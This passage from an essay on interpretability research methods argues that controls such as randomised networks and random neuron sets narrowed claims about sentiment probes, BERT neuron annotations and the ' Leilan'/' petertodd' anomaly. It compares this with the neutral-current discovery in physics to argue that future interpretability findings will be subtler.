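Large effects are less likely to be due to chance, but several still didn't hold up. The sentiment probes did much better than guessing but didn't beat randomised networks. The annotators of BERT's neurons saw patterns nearly six times as often as in random sets. The frequent appearance of " Leilan" in poems requested about " petertodd" was also repeatable, but it was poor evidence of a stable character. In each case, a control removed or narrowed the interpretation, which a larger sample wouldn't have done.

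Small effects can also be real. The physicists who found neutral currents relied on about one photograph in 2,900. They had to rule out other interactions that leave similar tracks, and the result also appeared in a different kind of detector.

The objection is still partly right, because none of the three anomalies was subtle. They are therefore weak evidence on whether open-ended inspection can reliably find subtle things. Olah and Jermyn note that mature fields have generally already found their most obvious patterns, and that the remaining work is to tease things apart carefully. If interpretability follows the same course, the next findings will be smaller, and researchers will need controls where they could once recognise effects by eye.
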